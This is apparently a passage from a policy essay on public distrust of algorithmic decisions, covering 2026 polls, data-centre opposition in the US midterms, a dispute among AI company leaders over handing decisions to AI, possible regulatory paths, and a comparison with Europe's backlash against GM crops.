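| Jobs | Effect of AI on the number of job opportunities | 70% expect fewer |
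| Data centres | Building one in your community | 65% oppose, 24% support |
| Safety | Threat to human survival (September poll) | 73% concerned |

People object to some machine decisions. They oppose AI supervisors by a wider margin (65 points) than data centres (41), and AI target selection by a narrower one (15). The question about scans is the closest in these polls to the experiments, because it includes a human alternative and specifies that the AI is better. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, which is evidence against the idea that accuracy settles the matter, but 84% would still want the AI involved.

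The question about supervisors has no such comparison. A respondent who refused might have been thinking about an AI supervisor's judgement or what would happen to the human supervisors.

In *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that more voters disapproved than approved of each of several government uses of AI tested by the Rainey Center, an American policy organisation. The questions concerned multi-billion-dollar contracts for technology companies to deploy AI in areas such as policing and immigration, so voters may have objected to the companies, the money or the deportations rather than to the use of AI. Harbath also reports that 81% thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters concerned only about jobs could have given that answer, so the figure doesn't show how many were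 concerned about algorithmic decisions such as those on parole.

### What the November elections showed

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of Congress after a campaign in which AI data centres were one of the main topics. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, Adam Mills reports in Newsweek (*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had hard-line policies on data centres, according to PBS News (*Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas, had called for a moratorium (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

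Votes against data centres are political backlash, but the complaint is mostly about local effects rather than algorithmic decisions. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use.

Some of the evidence that AI decided races for Congress is also weaker than it looks. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". This is evidence that their AI records hurt them only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who won. If four in five House Republicans were boosters, we would expect 12 of any 15 chosen at random to be boosters.

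Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. That probably understates its influence, because a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would probably say "cost of living". But nobody has found that decisions by algorithms moved votes. The closest evidence is a remark by Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI did but felt that the world was "less and less in their control". The British respondents who read about AI in tax offices and courts reported much the same feeling.

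### The argument over letting AI decide

Later that month the leaders of the AI companies argued in public about whether machines should have decision-making power at all. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that some employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it do so is irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they argue people ought to use if statistics show they are safer.

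The report also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans make worse decisions.

Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

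Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control without changing what they built. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his reply did not address the earlier remarks.

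The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest, since nobody quoted wants AI to replace elected government. Amodei's main defence was to distinguish AI governing society from AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. That distinction works well for cars and drugs, but not for benefit claims or bail hearings, because deciding one is both a task that software can complete and an exercise of the state's power over somebody. Most of the systems that have caused scandals make decisions of this kind, and neither side said what should happen with them.

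The case for handing decisions to AI is based on good results (output legitimacy), while Amodei's reply and the critics' complaints are both based on people having a say (input legitimacy). The public seems to want both, judging by the 81% who chose to have a human and an AI read their scans.

According to Mills, some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing decisions to AI will feed the backlash against the technology. If they're right, people could come to distrust a council's housing software because of what executives said about superintelligence. Such distrust could change how governments use and regulate AI in at least four ways.

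### Limits on punishment and high stakes

Lawmakers could restrict algorithms only where a decision is serious or punitive, because scandals produce specific victims, who ask for specific laws. Narrow laws would also meet less opposition. A few insurers would object to a ban on software refusing medical care, but banks and government departments would object to a ban on all automated decisions.

Several laws already take this approach, including the EU's list of high-risk uses and the American state laws on health insurance. Raviv's experiments on help and punishment suggest that such laws would match public opinion.

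Polls suggest that opposition to AI depends on how it is used. Commenting on a Quinnipiac survey from April 2025, the business professor Tamilla Triantoro said the public resisted AI in "jobs, loans, and healthcare" but was more open to it in policing and facial recognition, possibly because people see these uses as protecting society (Quinnipiac University Poll (2025)). If so, people object most to decisions they can imagine being made about them, and most don't imagine being arrested. In the March 2026 poll, respondents were evenly split on military surveillance by AI (45% for, 44% against) and more opposed to its use in selecting targets. Limits on police software may therefore be the first to be lifted when crime rises, as in New Orleans.

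A law that let software approve welfare claims but not refuse them, modelled on Texas's rule for health insurance, would be a sign that distrust of algorithms is shaping AI governance. If lawmakers apply such rules only to insurance, the rules probably stem more from long-standing anger at insurers than from distrust of algorithms.

### Human sign-off with little substance

Both parties and every company in the November dispute support "human control," partly because the phrase commits them to little. A legislature can require a person to approve each decision while the agency keeps its software and most of its savings, and voters hear that a human is in charge. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's respondents considered light human involvement about as fair as decisions made by officials alone, so an agency gains little public approval by paying for more.

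This is the most likely of the four paths in the next few years, because it is the easiest for everyone except the people the software misjudges. Ofqual had already argued in 2020 that human involvement kept its grades outside the rules on automated decisions.

Courts and the risk of scandal could stop human review from becoming an empty safeguard. Courts may look at what the human reviewer does, as the EU's Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA credit score case. An empty safeguard can also cause a scandal itself, as the UK experiment on tax, welfare and bail suggests.

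The time officials spend on each case is the easiest thing to check. An official who signs 400 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day spends just over a minute on each, which is not enough to read a file. If agencies publish the number of reviewers but not how many cases each one handles or how many decisions they overturn, it's reasonable to suspect that the review is superficial.

### Gradual acceptance

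People may get used to algorithms that assess their taxes, as they got used to cash machines. As systems make fewer mistakes and more people use AI themselves, the remaining dislike could fade, along with the demand for special rules. The best evidence for this is that aversion has fallen across two decades of consumer experiments. AI use is also growing. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research something, up from 37% eleven months earlier.

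But over the same eleven months, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and it was still 53% in September. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup describes a "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future. This pattern makes it hard to believe that familiarity alone will reassure people, though it doesn't show that using AI makes them afraid of it, because wealthy countries differ from poor ones in many ways.

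Wuttke and colleagues' idea of "failure by success" also implies that early approval would turn into disapproval. But all these polls measure feelings about AI in general, and a person can hate the AI industry and still be content with an automatic tax refund.

California will provide a better test. From January 2027, its rules will let people opt out of automated decisions in many cases. If few people opt out, and fewer do each year, they are accepting the algorithms, or at least not making the effort to avoid them. To tell which, someone would have to count only people who had read the opt-out notice.

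### General hostility

Distrust of AI as a whole could stop useful systems along with harmful ones. Worries about bills, jobs, rogue AI and unfair decisions could merge, and politicians might find it easier to oppose anything called AI than to explain why one program is better than another. This could start with reports of misuse. In the American experiments on election campaigns, reading about deceptive uses of AI made people more willing to halt AI development altogether.

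Some of the conditions for distrust to steer AI governance are in place. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 30% wanted those companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. That leaves few people the public would believe if they defended a good system.

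Other evidence suggests hostility to AI has limits. Another 47% in the Quinnipiac poll only wanted companies to slow down, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. Harbath reports that 53% of voters use an AI tool at least once a week.

Hostility may also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it barely changed (45% and 44%). If the parties divide over AI, Democratic states might restrict harmless systems while Republican states defend bad ones. So far, though, the backlash against Flock's cameras has crossed party lines.

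It would be evidence of general hostility to AI if a government dropped a system that helps people, such as Santa Clara County's tool for finding homeless people who need housing, when nobody had shown a fault in it and the only stated objection was that it used AI. Oregon's decision to drop its child protection tool comes close, but critics had raised specific concerns about racial disparities. Cancelling a bad system or rejecting a data centre isn't evidence of general hostility.

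### What happened to genetically modified crops

Europe has already had one broad backlash against a technology, genetically modified (GM) crops. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 to May 2004, although no law ordered the halt. National governments had to vote on each application, and in June 1999 five of them (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain.

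British shoppers' early acceptance of GM food did not predict the later backlash. A clearly labelled GM tomato paste sold very well after supermarkets introduced it in 1996. But that March, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. That autumn, American GM soya began to arrive mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained it. By 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients and had stopped selling the tomato paste. Nobody had shown that the paste harmed anyone, but distrust caused by the beef scandal and the unavoidable soya had spread to it.

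The EU introduced labelling rules for GM food and resumed approvals, but public opinion did not recover. EU farmers still grow almost no GM crops except one type of maize, mostly in Spain, and in 2015 more than half of the member states used a new right to ban the growing of GM crops in all or part of their territory. Yet Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year for animal feed, and the law does not require a label on the meat. Public hostility removed GM food from where shoppers would notice it. A backlash against AI might likewise remove it from job interviews but leave it in back offices, where people are least able to contest it.

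The comparison fails partly because GM crops needed permission before anyone could sell them, so a few governments could stop them all by withholding it. A welfare office can start using a fraud score without anyone's permission, so a hostile public would have to find and stop each system separately. Data centres are much more like GM crops in this respect because they need planning permission, which may be one reason American campaigns against them have won so often.

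Shoppers also lost almost nothing by refusing GM food, since shops sold ordinary tomatoes too. But many people already rely on AI, and the governments that would have to ban it save money by using it. South Africa's social security agency fears it could not function without its automated checks, whereas no European treasury depended on GM maize.

The biggest difference is that Robodebt and the Dutch benefits system did serious harm, while people often bring up GM crops to warn that a frightened public can block something safe. Someone who distrusts the next fraud score because of those two systems has much better grounds than a shopper who stopped buying GM tomato paste because of mad cow disease.
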